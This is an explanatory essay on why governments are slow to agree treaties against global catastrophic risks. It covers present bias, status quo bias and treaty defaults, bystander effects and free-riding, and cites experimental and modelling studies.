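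In the model, treaties do better when each country's obligation is fixed rather than growing as more countries join. Without present bias, no country would sign such a treaty. With present bias at β = 0.5, every country would accept cuts of up to three times what it would otherwise make, even if the harm is fully shared. That is still far too little, because with twenty identical countries and fully shared harm, the best common level of cuts would be forty times what each would make alone.

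Harstad and Kessler's real-world examples are mostly about habitats and wildlife. The Ramsar Convention on Wetlands took effect in 1975 with 23 countries and now has 172, although its duties have hardly grown. This is consistent with the model, but a country can join by listing a single wetland, so the ease of joining may explain the growth just as well.

Later governments also have to keep the commitment. In the example, next year's government values postponing the cost again at 2 and paying it at 0.5, so it will pay on time only if the penalty for missing the deadline is greater than 1.5. In Harstad and Kessler's model, the penalty is that other members may stop cooperating, but a strongly present-biased government gives this little weight because it comes later. Compliance is impossible unless β is greater than 1/δ − 1, or about 0.11 when δ is 0.9. The model also predicts smaller treaties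 if the costs begin at once. If governments can already bind their successors through domestic law, present bias no longer adds any members in the model.

Harstad and Kessler's model, in which the temptation to stray makes signing attractive, is in some tension with the experiment on American policy elites, who became less willing to sign a trade agreement once they heard that their country might not comply. The two could be consistent if leaders want to bind their successors but doubt that a treaty will do so.

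Harstad and Kessler's results concern how many countries join and whether they comply, not how quickly they agree. The effect on speed is inferred from the timing of costs. Present bias should slow treaties that impose costs immediately and speed up those whose costs start later. A framework convention looks like the second kind, since signing it imposes few immediate costs, but it does little to bind governments because later ones can refuse the protocols.

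### Is prevention worth it to people now alive?

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that, at least in the United States, low government spending on preventing catastrophes is not explained simply by the benefits going mainly to people not yet born. They use the cost-benefit method that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their main risk figures come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of disaster over the next century at 10 per cent from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85 per cent per decade. If everyone is equally exposed, the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly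 ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and research on AI safety, at a cost of less than $400 billion over the decade. They assume the package would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest official figure, that is worth $1.27 trillion. They discount it at 7 per cent a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans alive today, so the benefits would exceed the cost even if future generations were not counted.

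The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure as modest and think 0.5 more likely, but nobody has measured what such a package would achieve. On their other assumptions, the package still breaks even for living Americans if it lowers the risk by just under 0.08 points. The risk estimates also rest on judgement, since no catastrophe on this scale has ever happened.

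If the figures are roughly right, present bias could explain the low spending but steep discounting cannot, because the calculation already uses a discount rate of 7 per cent. To be cautious, Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole cost comes at the start of the decade and the benefit at the end. On that assumption, a government with β below about 0.77 would reject the package on behalf of people now living, but approve it as a plan for later. Voters who reward only direct payments would have the same effect.

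One country could fund most of the package alone, so the lack of an international agreement is no excuse for neglecting it. Cooperation would justify more spending. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost.

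In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) suggest a different reason why people neglect dangers that would affect everyone at once. In their model, a person faces a yearly risk m of dying individually and a yearly risk M of human extinction. Someone who cares only about themselves multiplies next year's welfare by (1 − m)(1 − M), so the two risks matter in the same way. Someone who cares equally about their descendants, in a population of constant size, multiplies it by 1 − M alone, because births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

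Learning that extinction is more likely therefore makes people less patient. If they come to believe that M is 1 per cent a year rather than 0.1 per cent, the weight they give to welfare fifty years away falls from 95 per cent to about 60 per cent. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater danger weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it, unless people believe that the preventive measure will lower the risk.

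That exception covers most of what a treaty is for, and how far it applies depends on the size of the reduction. If each year of survival is worth 1 and the yearly risk is M, the expected total is 1/M. A small, fixed reduction is worth less when the danger is greater. Cutting the yearly risk by half a percentage point raises the total from 100 to 200 if the risk starts at 1 per cent, but only from 50 to 67 if it starts at 2 per cent. But a treaty that brought the risk down to 0.1 per cent would raise the total to 1,000 in either case, a gain of 900 from the lower starting risk and 950 from the higher one. The paradox therefore weakens the case for partial measures, which are what negotiators usually agree on, but not the case for a treaty that nearly removes the danger.

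This model also uses a constant discount rate, and Growiec and Prettner leave out present bias. A government that reasoned as they describe would turn down a weak treaty at the outset rather than keep promising to sign next year.

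## Status quo bias and the pull of existing rules

Status quo bias, the preference for what already exists, could make a government turn down even a treaty that required little and brought immediate benefits. Present bias, by contrast, can delay a treaty only if its burdens come before its benefits.

### Experiments on existing options

The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named the bias in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They asked students to imagine inheriting money and choosing between shares in a moderately risky company, shares in a riskier one, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some students read that the inheritance was in cash. Others read that most of it was already in one of the four investments, and that moving it would cost almost nothing. Students were more likely to choose an investment when it was described as the existing one, and less likely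 when another investment was.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser saw a similar pattern in real decisions. When Harvard University offered its staff new health plans, new employees chose them more often than long-serving employees did. Some long-serving employees may have had good reasons to keep their old plans, such as a doctor they liked, so the questionnaire is a clearer test of status quo bias.

The law professor Russell Korobkin ran experiments, published in 1998, that are closer to treaty-making. Law students advised a delivery company on a contract with a customer. The law set a default term on the company's liability for late parcels, which the two sides could replace. Some students read that the default made the company liable for every loss, and others read that it limited liability to foreseeable losses. The students wanted more money to give up limited liability when it was the default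 than they would pay to get it when it was not.

In the standard economic theory of contracts, parties who can bargain easily will agree on the same terms whatever the default. Broude takes Korobkin's results as evidence against this. The students in Korobkin's study favoured the default even when they could easily replace it and gained no tactical advantage by keeping it. Standard printed terms had a similar effect, although they bind nobody until the parties sign.

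### Loss aversion

Most researchers attribute status quo bias to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. People judge losses against a starting point, and van Aaken notes that the law often sets that point.

Suppose a state weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. Existing law gives it freedom of action worth 10, and a treaty would replace this with protection worth 14. The state values the change at 14 − 20 = −6 and refuses to join. If the treaty were already in force, the state would value leaving it at 10 − 28 = −18 and would stay. An unbiased state would prefer the treaty by 4 in both situations.

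Loss aversion also makes package deals harder to reach. Negotiators often link several issues so that a state's gains on some can make up for its losses on others. A state that gains 6 on each of two issues and loses 8 on a third gains 4 overall, but if it counts the loss double, it values the package at −4. Van Aaken suggests that a reluctance to lose on any single issue helps explain the deadlock in the Doha Round of world trade talks.

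Loss aversion can also favour action. In the research on political leaders that van Aaken reviews, people who think their situation is getting worse become more willing to take risks. Ministers who measure losses from their country's present safety will see a treaty as a way to avoid the loss that an approaching danger would bring, while those who measure from their present freedom of action will see the treaty itself as a loss, because it would limit that freedom.

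Loss aversion may be the wrong explanation for officials' status quo bias, since elites seem more attached to the status quo than other people but less averse to losses. Samuelson and Zeckhauser mentioned other possible causes, including the cost of switching and the wish to avoid regret. Like lawyers who reuse standard clauses, ministers may also expect more blame when something new fails than when an existing rule does.

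### Guzman against Broude

Guzman objects that the consent rule blocks changes that would raise total welfare. This objection relies on two standards of efficiency. A change is a Pareto improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses. It is a Kaldor–Hicks improvement if the winners gain more than the losers lose. The ban described earlier meets only the Kaldor–Hicks standard, because two states gain 10 each and a third loses 4. Guzman would relax the consent rule so that more changes of this kind could pass.

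This diagnosis assumes that states accept any change that leaves them better off, which Broude doubts. If states are averse to change itself, some will also reject Pareto improvements, and a reform can fail even though every state would gain from it. Broude thinks this makes the case against the consent rule stronger than Guzman realised.

In Guzman's account, the consent rule keeps old law in place. Broude suggests instead that states may keep the consent rule because they already prefer old law and the rule lets them act on that preference. If so, relaxing the rule would not be enough, because states would still avoid change under the new procedure or would not use it at all.

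Broude cites the World Trade Organization (WTO) as evidence. Its rules allow members to make many decisions by majority vote, including some amendments to its treaties, but in practice they still decide almost everything by consensus.

A simpler explanation is that a veto protects a member from large losses. Suppose a member expects ten proposals, and would gain 1 from each of nine and lose 20 from the tenth. If a majority passed all ten, it would end up 11 worse off. Under consensus it can block the tenth, and even if other members block the other nine, it ends up at 0. A government with perfect judgement could therefore prefer consensus, and it might refuse to outvote others today in case they outvote it tomorrow. The same reasoning applies to arms talks that work by consensus, such as those on autonomous weapons, where military powers have obvious interests to protect.

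Both explanations predict that WTO members will seldom vote, so we cannot tell from Broude's example which is right. Other cases seem to support the veto explanation. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty took it to a majority vote within days of failing to adopt it by consensus, which would be unlikely if they were strongly averse to changing procedure. WTO members also gave up the veto that once let a losing state block a ruling against it. They did so as part of a larger bargain, as one would expect if governments value a veto but will trade it for enough in return.

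Broude proposes a better test. States can make the same legal change by replacing a treaty, amending it, adding an optional protocol or negotiating a separate treaty. The content is the same whichever route they choose, but the default differs. If one route succeeds more often than another, the default may be the reason, though Broude accepts that there could be others. He also proposes comparing how readily states agree among themselves to depart from customary law, treaties and soft law. This would test whether states have the bias, instead of assuming it.

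### What Galbraith found

*Treaty Options* (Galbraith, 2013) provides the best evidence on defaults in treaties. Galbraith uses "treaty option" to mean any legal device that lets a state join a treaty but choose how much of it to accept. One common option lets each member decide whether the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, may hear disputes about the treaty. Treaties word this choice in different ways.

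| How the treaty words the choice | Position of a silent member | Members accepting the court |
|---|---|---|
| The court has jurisdiction, and a state can use its general right to make reservations to exclude it | Accepts the court | 95% |
| The court has jurisdiction, and a clause says that states may opt out | Accepts the court | 80% |
| The court has jurisdiction only over states that opt in | Does not accept the court | 5% |

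Van Aaken reports the highest and lowest of these figures. The middle one comes from Hyvarinen's *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*, which summarises Galbraith's findings for climate negotiators. The UN climate convention uses opt-in wording, and only the Netherlands had opted in when Hyvarinen wrote.

States can accept or refuse the court's jurisdiction under all three wordings, yet the acceptance rate is 75 percentage points lower with an opt-in clause than with an opt-out clause. Galbraith argues that behavioural economics, unlike rational choice theory, can explain differences like this.

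Status quo bias does not explain everything in the table, however. The two kinds of treaty in the upper rows have the same default, but fewer states accept the court when the text mentions that they may refuse. The clause may remind officials that they can refuse, or negotiators may add it when they know that some states object to the court.

Galbraith compared two ways in which states can usually accept an extra commitment under a human rights treaty, such as letting individuals bring complaints to an international committee. A state either makes a declaration under a clause in the main treaty or joins a separate optional protocol. States mostly join the protocols at much higher rates than they make the declarations. A preference for the default would not produce this difference, because a state that does nothing is not bound under either method. A protocol probably gets more attention from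 ministers and campaigners because it is a separate treaty rather than a clause near the end of a long text. Hyvarinen mentions this kind of effect, which psychologists call salience, alongside the preference for defaults.

The gap between opt-in and opt-out clauses also has rival explanations. If many governments distrust the court, they may insist on an opt-in clause and then decline to use it, so distrust would explain both the wording and the low acceptance. Hyvarinen writes that Galbraith's results still point strongly to the wording after other factors are taken into account. Van Aaken calls the differences statistically significant, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not rule out earlier distrust.

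Reciprocity could also produce the gap without any bias. A state can normally take another to court only if both have accepted the court's jurisdiction. In a treaty with 101 members, accepting lets a state sue only five countries if 5 per cent of the others have accepted, but 95 countries if 95 per cent have. A well-informed government might therefore do whatever most others do, and the default would only determine which choice became common. This explanation does not apply to complaints by individuals under human rights treaties, because accepting those complaints gives a state no right to sue anyone.

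Or governments may not care much. If a treaty is unlikely to produce a lawsuit, officials have little reason to prepare a declaration either way, and even a little paperwork is enough to stop them. Opting out may also be slightly embarrassing because it publicly signals that a state distrusts the court, while few people notice a failure to opt in.

I doubt any of these accounts for the whole gap, but they make it hard to say how much is due to bias. It seems clear that many governments don't have a firm enough view about the court to act on it whatever the wording. The finding concerns a secondary clause in treaties that the states had already decided to join, so it doesn't show whether a default would have nearly as much influence on the decision to join a treaty that restricts a state's weapons or industry.

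Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a member can choose in advance among several ways of settling disputes, and a member that chooses nothing gets arbitration. States that do choose almost always pick a court, according to the *Introduction to the Symposium on Sara McLaughlin Mitchell & Andrew P. Owsiak*. If the states that don't choose have similar preferences, the default gives them a procedure that few would have picked. But they may have accepted the default because arbitration suits them.

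### Familiar clauses in environmental treaties

Attachment to existing rules can also help a new treaty, if it resembles the old ones. In *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020) studied, mainly from 2004 to 2014, how much notice 619 environmental treaties require before a state can leave. About 34 per cent of the treaties require exactly twelve months, just over a quarter require less, about 2 per cent require more, and the rest do not specify a period.

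The more treaties a state had already signed with a particular notice period, the more likely it was to sign another with the same one. Going from one such treaty to four roughly doubled the odds. This estimate accounts for the treaty's subject, its popularity, how demanding it was and whether other states from the same region had signed. States do not seem to have been copying one another, because notice periods that were common worldwide did not attract more signatures.

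Peacock and colleagues offer two reasons for this, both concerning the experts who advise governments on treaty after treaty. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Experts may also support familiar clauses to show that their earlier advice was sound and to hide their uncertainty about new ones. The data cannot separate these reasons, and an adviser protecting a reputation has not necessarily misjudged anything.

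Another possible explanation is that organisations sponsoring many treaties tend to reuse their own standard clauses, and that the same governments tend to join those treaties. The controls for region and subject remove some of this effect but perhaps not all.

Peacock and colleagues expect familiarity to matter most for routine clauses that cost little, because governments study expensive decisions more carefully. If they are right, familiar wording might persuade a few more states with little at stake to sign a treaty on catastrophic risk, but it would have less effect on the states whose restraint matters most.

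### Letting silence count as agreement

Treaty drafters can decide what a government's silence will mean, whatever the reason for it. According to Hyvarinen, Galbraith advises negotiators who want a strong treaty to avoid opt-in clauses and instead use opt-out clauses or rely on the ordinary right to make reservations, with optional protocols as a fallback. The 1973 convention on pollution from ships has an opt-out clause, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, quotes in its work on reservations. A state that joins can reject any of three optional annexes by declaration, but if it makes no declaration, all three bind it.

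Drafters can use the same idea for amendments, where it may save more time. Under an opt-out procedure, the original treaty provides that certain amendments will take effect on a set date unless enough members object.

Under the 1960 version of the international convention on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the members had accepted it. The UN's shipping agency adopted amendments six times between 1966 and 1973, but none took effect because too few governments accepted them. In 1974 governments adopted a new version that reversed the default for most technical rules. An amendment now takes effect unless more than a third of the members, or members with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object in time. A state can still opt out of a particular amendment by objecting to it. Members have amended the convention many times since the change.

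Governments probably did not oppose most of the earlier amendments, since their delegates had adopted them. Some governments may have preferred the old rules because they were old, but ministries and parliaments may also have had more urgent business. The opt-out procedure works equally well against both causes of delay, so it is a good remedy, but its success is poor evidence of status quo bias.

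The procedure is compatible with the consent rule because states agree to it in advance and can refuse what it produces. This reliance on consent is also its main limitation. The procedure cannot produce the first treaty, because a state's silence does not bind it before it has joined anything. After that, it brings in only inattentive or indifferent states, because a government that expects a serious loss will notice the deadline and object. Some parliaments may also dislike a procedure that lets new duties take effect without their vote.

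Van Aaken suggests a variation in which an opt-out expires unless the state renews it. A state whose original reason for objecting no longer applies would then have to defend its exemption every few years or lose it. This could gradually bring in states that no longer care about their exemption, though a determined opponent would keep renewing.

### Resistance to change without bias

The economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in *Resistance to Reform* (1991) that even rational voters can reject a reform that would benefit most of them. This can happen simply because some voters do not know whether they will be among the winners.

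Suppose ten states vote by majority on a treaty. Four know that they will gain 5 each. Among the other six, two will gain 5 each and four will lose 4 each, but none of the six knows which group it will be in. Each of them therefore expects

(2 × 5 − 4 × 4)/6 = −1

and votes no. The treaty fails by six votes to four. If it had passed, six states would have gained 30 between them and four would have lost 16, for a total gain of 14.

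If the treaty had already come into force by accident, the states would know how it affected them, and a vote to repeal it would fail by six to four. The same ten states would thus reject the treaty before trying it and keep it afterwards, which an observer could easily mistake for status quo bias.

Existing arrangements can still change despite this effect. States might adopt a treaty that looks good in advance, discover that most of them lose by it, and then repeal it. They can correct bad reforms in this way, but they never try good reforms that look bad in advance, so they don't learn how valuable those reforms are. The consent rule makes the problem worse because each of the six uncertain states can stay out of the treaty even if a majority would accept it.

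Under majority voting, a study showing each state whether it would gain or lose could solve the problem. The two hidden winners would vote yes, and the treaty would pass by six to four. Under the consent rule, the same study would persuade those two but also confirm to the four losers that they would lose, so the winners would still have to pay them to agree.

Compensation can work before anyone knows who the losers are. If the four certain winners promised each of the other six states a payment of 1.5, every uncertain state would expect to gain 0.5. The payments would cost the four winners 9 of their 20, leaving them with 11. But the four would have to pay in advance or bind themselves firmly, because once the treaty was in force, they could form a majority with the two newly revealed winners and cancel the payments.

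A right to leave also helps, provided that states learn quickly how the treaty affects them. If a losing state could withdraw after losing only 1, each uncertain state would expect (2 × 5 − 4 × 1)/6 = 1 and would vote to join. The four losers would leave once they knew, and the six winners would remain. That may be good enough for a trade agreement, but four departures might undo a treaty on a danger that any one state could impose on everyone.

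Changing the default would not affect the decisions of the six uncertain states. Each expects to lose 1, so it would decline to opt in and would also object under an opt-out procedure. A study of who gains and who loses would change their votes, but a state that rejected the treaty only because it was new would have no reason to change its vote in response.

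## Diffusion of responsibility and free-riding

Present bias and status quo bias could slow a government even if it faced a danger alone. When the danger threatens every country, the government has another reason to wait, because somebody else could deal with it. Diffusion of responsibility means that each member of a group feels less obliged to act because others could act. Free-riding means leaving others to provide a benefit that one will share anyway. Naming one government as responsible might end the diffusion of responsibility, but it would do little about free-riding.

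### The seizure experiment

In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York, and the *New York Times* reported that at least 38 witnesses had done nothing to help. Later researchers have questioned that account. Commentators at the time blamed the coldness of city life, but in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, the psychologists Darley and Latané (1968) suspected that each witness had held back partly because others were present.

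They tested this on students at New York University. Each student sat alone in a small room and joined a discussion over an intercom, apparently with one, two or five other people. In fact all the other voices were recordings. One of the voices, which had mentioned a tendency to have seizures, began to stammer, begged for help, choked and went silent. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing. The researchers timed how long she took to leave the room and report the emergency. (The main comparison used only women, but men in one version responded about as fast.)

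| Who could apparently hear the seizure | Students | Reported it before the voice was cut off | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student alone | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| The student and one other | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| The student and four others | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

In Darley and Latané's experiment, every student who thought she was the only listener eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62 per cent of those who believed that four others could hear it. The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned, and many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought that these students were still deciding whether to help.

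Students who knew that others were listening said this had not affected what they did, but the comparison between groups shows that it had. If ministers are also unaware of the effect, researchers will not find evidence of it in their memoirs.

If five listeners act independently and each has a 31 per cent chance of reporting the seizure in time, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 per cent, almost the same as the 85 per cent for a lone listener. But the victim waits longer for help. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds a lone listener would have helped in about half of cases, and a group of five in none. The experiment is therefore a better analogy for slow agreements than for agreements that are never reached. Even so, the size of the group makes up for each listener's lower chance of helping only because one helper is enough.

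### Evidence from other emergencies

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 estimates from studies with more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation on average. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies and among bystanders who were not strangers.

In an experiment by Fischer and colleagues, described in The Psychologist, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small, 50 per cent of participants who were alone went to help, but only 6 per cent of those who had company did. When he was large and threatening, 44 per cent of those who were alone and 40 per cent of those who had company went to help. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous situation as an emergency more quickly, which makes them more likely to help. However, *A golden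 age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review of research using cameras, cites a study by Lindegaard and colleagues in which the level of danger made no difference to how likely bystanders were to intervene.

In the largest camera study, *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined 219 public conflicts filmed by street cameras in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help a victim in 91 per cent of them. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened. Each additional bystander was associated with about 10 per cent higher odds that somebody would intervene.

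These figures do not refute the seizure experiment, because Philpot and colleagues did not test whether each person was less likely to help in a crowd than alone. They also defined help broadly enough to include a calming gesture. The diplomatic equivalent might be a statement of concern, which governments can usually issue without difficulty.

The later evidence suggests that the bystander effect should be weak among governments once they recognise an emergency, because their officials deal with the same foreign colleagues for years. But when scientists warn of a future pandemic, nobody is visibly in distress, so diffusion of responsibility is most plausible before any government has proposed a treaty.

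### Three reasons to leave it to others

Suppose a scientific academy warns forty health ministries that a type of virus experiment could start a pandemic, and none of them responds. The officials may feel that the problem is not especially theirs. Or they may notice that no other ministry seems worried and conclude that the warning is exaggerated. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. *Defending Others Online*, a study of how people respond to online hate, describes it as a chain of mistaken assumptions in which each person takes the others' inaction as a sign that no help is needed. Or the officials may believe the warning and feel responsible, but still prefer that other countries pay for safer laboratories.

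| Explanation | What officials believe in private | What should get them to act |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | The danger is real, but others could deal with it just as well | Making one ministry responsible by name |
| Misreading others' calm | The danger is probably exaggerated | Publishing the other ministries' private assessments |
| Free-riding | The danger is real, and it is cheaper if others pay | Rewards or penalties that depend on the ministry's own contribution |

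If internal risk assessments showed that officials rated the danger as low because others seemed unconcerned, that would be evidence that they had misread the calm. Diffusion of responsibility is harder to tell from free-riding, because naming a ministry changes how responsible its officials feel but also exposes them to blame, which gives even a calculating official a reason to act. A private request from the academy to one ministry would distinguish the two better, because the public would not know whom to blame.

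Students in the seizure experiment could not see or hear how the others reacted, so pluralistic ignorance cannot explain why some did not help. The design does not rule out deliberate free-riding, because a student who found it awkward to leave her room might reasonably have hoped that somebody else would go.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Andreas Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) showed how calculation alone can produce the bystander pattern. In his game, one volunteer, at a cost c, secures a benefit b for each of the N players. If nobody volunteers, nobody gets anything. The players choose at the same time and cannot talk. Because c is less than b, each would rather volunteer than have nobody volunteer.

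In the symmetric equilibrium, every player does nothing with the same probability q. A player who volunteers is sure of b − c. A player who does nothing receives b unless the N − 1 others also do nothing, and so expects b(1 − q^(N−1)). Players are willing to leave their choice to chance only if these two values are equal, which requires q^(N−1) = c/b. The probability that nobody acts is then

q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

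If the cost of acting is a quarter of the benefit, two players each do nothing 25 per cent of the time, and both do nothing about 6 per cent of the time. With ten players, each does nothing about 86 per cent of the time, and all ten do nothing about 21 per cent of the time. Adding more players raises the probability that nobody acts only slightly, because it never exceeds 25 per cent.

The seizure results roughly follow this pattern. With two listeners, 62 per cent of students reported the seizure in time, which implies a c/b of 0.38 in Diekmann's model. The model then predicts 21 per cent for five listeners, but Darley and Latané observed 31 per cent. That group had only 13 students, so the gap may be due to chance. The students probably did not calculate anything, since most remembered having few clear thoughts during the seizure. But their behaviour does not show that people in groups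 judge their own interests badly.

The volunteer's dilemma applies to the stages of treaty-making that one actor can complete. A single government can put a danger on an agenda, draft a text or host the first conference, and the others benefit whether or not they helped. The head of the WHO played this role for the tobacco convention. The game also has equilibria in which one known player always volunteers and the others never do, so the task always gets done. Agreeing on a chair or lead country can therefore prevent inaction, even if the burden of volunteering stays the same.

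Diekmann's model offers surprising grounds for optimism about catastrophic risks. If the cost of volunteering is only 1 per cent of the benefit, ten players all fail to act just 0.6 per cent of the time. Hosting a conference costs very little compared with a pandemic, so calculating governments should seldom all fail to host one, unless they doubt it would achieve anything.

Most treaties need several contributors, so states often have good reason to doubt that acting alone will work. A state that volunteers alone may bear the burden and get nothing. Models in which one volunteer is enough therefore don't fit most treaties. If a ban works only when ten states all keep it, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of doing so, the ban succeeds about 35 per cent of the time. Each additional state whose compliance is required makes success less likely, whereas additional bystanders at a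 street fight make it more likely that someone will help.

### Games about a shared danger

Economists study free-riding with public-goods games. Each player divides some money between a private account and a common pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it out equally. With four players and a pot that doubles, a player who puts in $1 gets back 50 cents, although the group gets back $2. The group earns the most when everyone contributes all their money, but each player earns more by keeping their own.

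Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026) examined 165 sources on climate games in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?*, a working paper not yet peer reviewed. The most common design was the threshold game, which they trace to a 2008 paper by Manfred Milinski and colleagues. Players must together raise a set sum, and if they fall short, they may lose their remaining money in a "catastrophe".

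Milinski's *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* describes an experiment in which groups of six students, with €40 each, had ten rounds to raise €120. If a group missed the target, its members risked losing all the money they had left. When the risk was 90 per cent, half the groups reached the target and the others narrowly missed it. When the risk was 50 or 10 per cent, nearly all the groups failed.

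Missing the target was reasonable when the risk was 10 per cent. A student who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded, whereas each student could expect to keep €36 if nobody paid anything. At 50 per cent, both options were worth €20. At 90 per cent, students in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep only €4 each, so those who missed the target passed up an agreement that would have made everybody better off.

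Free-riding was not a safe choice when missing the target carried a 90 per cent risk of losing the money a student had kept. If the other five had paid €100 between them, the last student could pay the remaining €20 and keep €20, or pay nothing and expect to keep €4. Students gained by holding back only if somebody else would make up the difference. Groups could fail because each member waited for others to contribute, even though all of them wanted to reach the target.

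Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, varied what players knew about the threshold, the amount their group had to contribute to avoid a catastrophe. Groups that knew the exact threshold usually avoided the catastrophe, even if they were unsure how much damage it would do. When groups did not know the threshold, cooperation collapsed.

Uncertainty about how much is needed to prevent a catastrophe can encourage free-riding. Suppose ten countries can prevent a catastrophe that would cost each of them 50 by contributing 150 in total. If nine have each contributed 15, the tenth will contribute the last 15 to avoid losing 50. Now suppose the total needed could be anywhere from 100 to 200, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each extra unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 5 to the ten countries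 together but only 0.5 to the country that contributes it. No country then wants to contribute, although all of them would gain if they could bind one another to do so.

If the damage were 40 or 60 with equal probability and the threshold were known, the tenth country would still expect to save 50 by paying 15. So how bad a disaster would be matters less than whether governments know what will prevent it, and for most global catastrophic risks they do not. Barrett and Dannenberg think this helps explain why governments agree on a shared climate goal and then act as if they were unaware of the danger.

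These games differ greatly from a treaty. Martin and colleagues count 92 studies that used only students, and 21 that used groups such as climate policymakers or people working in affected industries. In most games, players give money, whereas climate policy often requires people to stop doing something they profit from, as would a treaty restricting a weapon or an industry. Two studies compared players' contributions in a game with their donations towards carbon credits and found that the contributions may be a poor guide to the donations. Lawford-Smith, in *Preventing Deterioration in International Cooperation For Global Justice*, points out that there is little evidence about cooperation among all or most countries, so it is hard to check the games against the behaviour of states.

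### Communication, reciprocity and exclusion

Most players in public-goods games are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect others to. Martin and colleagues add that people greatly underestimate how many others support climate action. Conditional cooperators may therefore hold back because they wrongly expect others not to contribute, much as bystanders mistake one another's calm for a sign that nothing is wrong. Letting players talk can correct this mistake and raise contributions, but only 17 of the studies allowed it.

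Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, cited in van Aaken's *Behavioral Aspects of the International Law of Global Public Goods and Common Pool Resources* (2018), found that players gave more to public goods and took less from shared resources when they could communicate and punish one another informally. Van Aaken argues that such findings can help lawyers design treaties, despite the "immense difference in context". She thinks negotiators already use some of these lessons, usually without recognising them as behavioural.

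Communication probably helps states less than it helps students in laboratory experiments. Students who otherwise cannot talk to each other learn a lot from one round of conversation, while diplomats already meet constantly and have reasons to exaggerate their good intentions. Diplomats usually lack a way to confirm one another's claims.

In another experiment that van Aaken cites, letting players expel members of their group raised contributions to nearly 100 per cent of what players had. Players expelled only the lowest contributors. In the last round, when expulsion was no longer possible, contributions fell sharply.

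A treaty can copy this only if it provides a benefit that members can deny to outsiders. Nobody can exclude a country from a safer climate or a world without a pandemic, so members have to attach another benefit, such as trade. Van Aaken cites the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the convention on trade in endangered species, which bans trade in listed species without the right certificates. Trade restrictions will not work well against a state that members depend on for essential goods.

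In a survey of the United States and 25 other countries, Tingley and Tomz found little support for cutting fossil fuel use only if other countries did the same. They found much more support for imposing economic sanctions on polluters and shaming them, especially if the polluters were violating a treaty. A working paper, *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, likewise reports that only unconditional pledges increased support for ambitious policy in foreign countries.

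Conditional cooperation may thus be less common among voters than among players. But survey respondents do not face the financial losses that players do when others fail to cooperate. A voter who supports unconditional cuts in a survey might object to a higher fuel bill if a neighbouring country did nothing. If the survey answers are sincere, though, public opinion alone does not explain a government's refusal to move first.

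### Arguments about whose job it is

States can agree that they share a responsibility and still disagree about how to divide it. Van Aaken (2014), in *Shared Responsibilities in International Law*, observes that states cooperate more than ever, but often not enough to solve shared problems. The UN climate convention gives its members "common but differentiated responsibilities", which means that every member has some responsibility but does not specify how much. Governments have argued ever since about whether to count past emissions, current emissions or emissions per person.

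Each of these measures is defensible, but they favour different countries. Suppose three countries need to cut emissions by 100 units between them. Country A industrialised early, country B is large and growing fast, and country C is small with very high emissions per person.

| Basis for dividing the cut | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past emissions | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Current emissions | 35 | 55 | 10 |
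| Emissions per person | 35 | 15 | 50 |

If each country offers the smallest share it can justify, the offers are 35, 15 and 10, a total of 60 out of the 100 units needed, and every government can say that it is doing its part. The shortfall might be due to free-riding, with each government choosing its argument to save money, but officials may also sincerely believe that the measure that favours their country is the fairest. A government's record on other treaties can help to distinguish the two explanations. If it sincerely believes that past damage should determine who pays, it should apply the same principle when it caused the damage itself.

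Responsibility can also be spread across institutions. Rules for dangerous virus experiments could fall to the World Health Organization, which coordinates responses to outbreaks, to the members of the Biological Weapons Convention, or to national laboratory regulators. Officials in each may assume that another body is handling the matter. An opponent of the rules can exploit this by telling each body that another one is the proper forum. Officials who are merely leaving the work to others will probably take it up once they learn that nobody else has, while an opponent will find a new objection.

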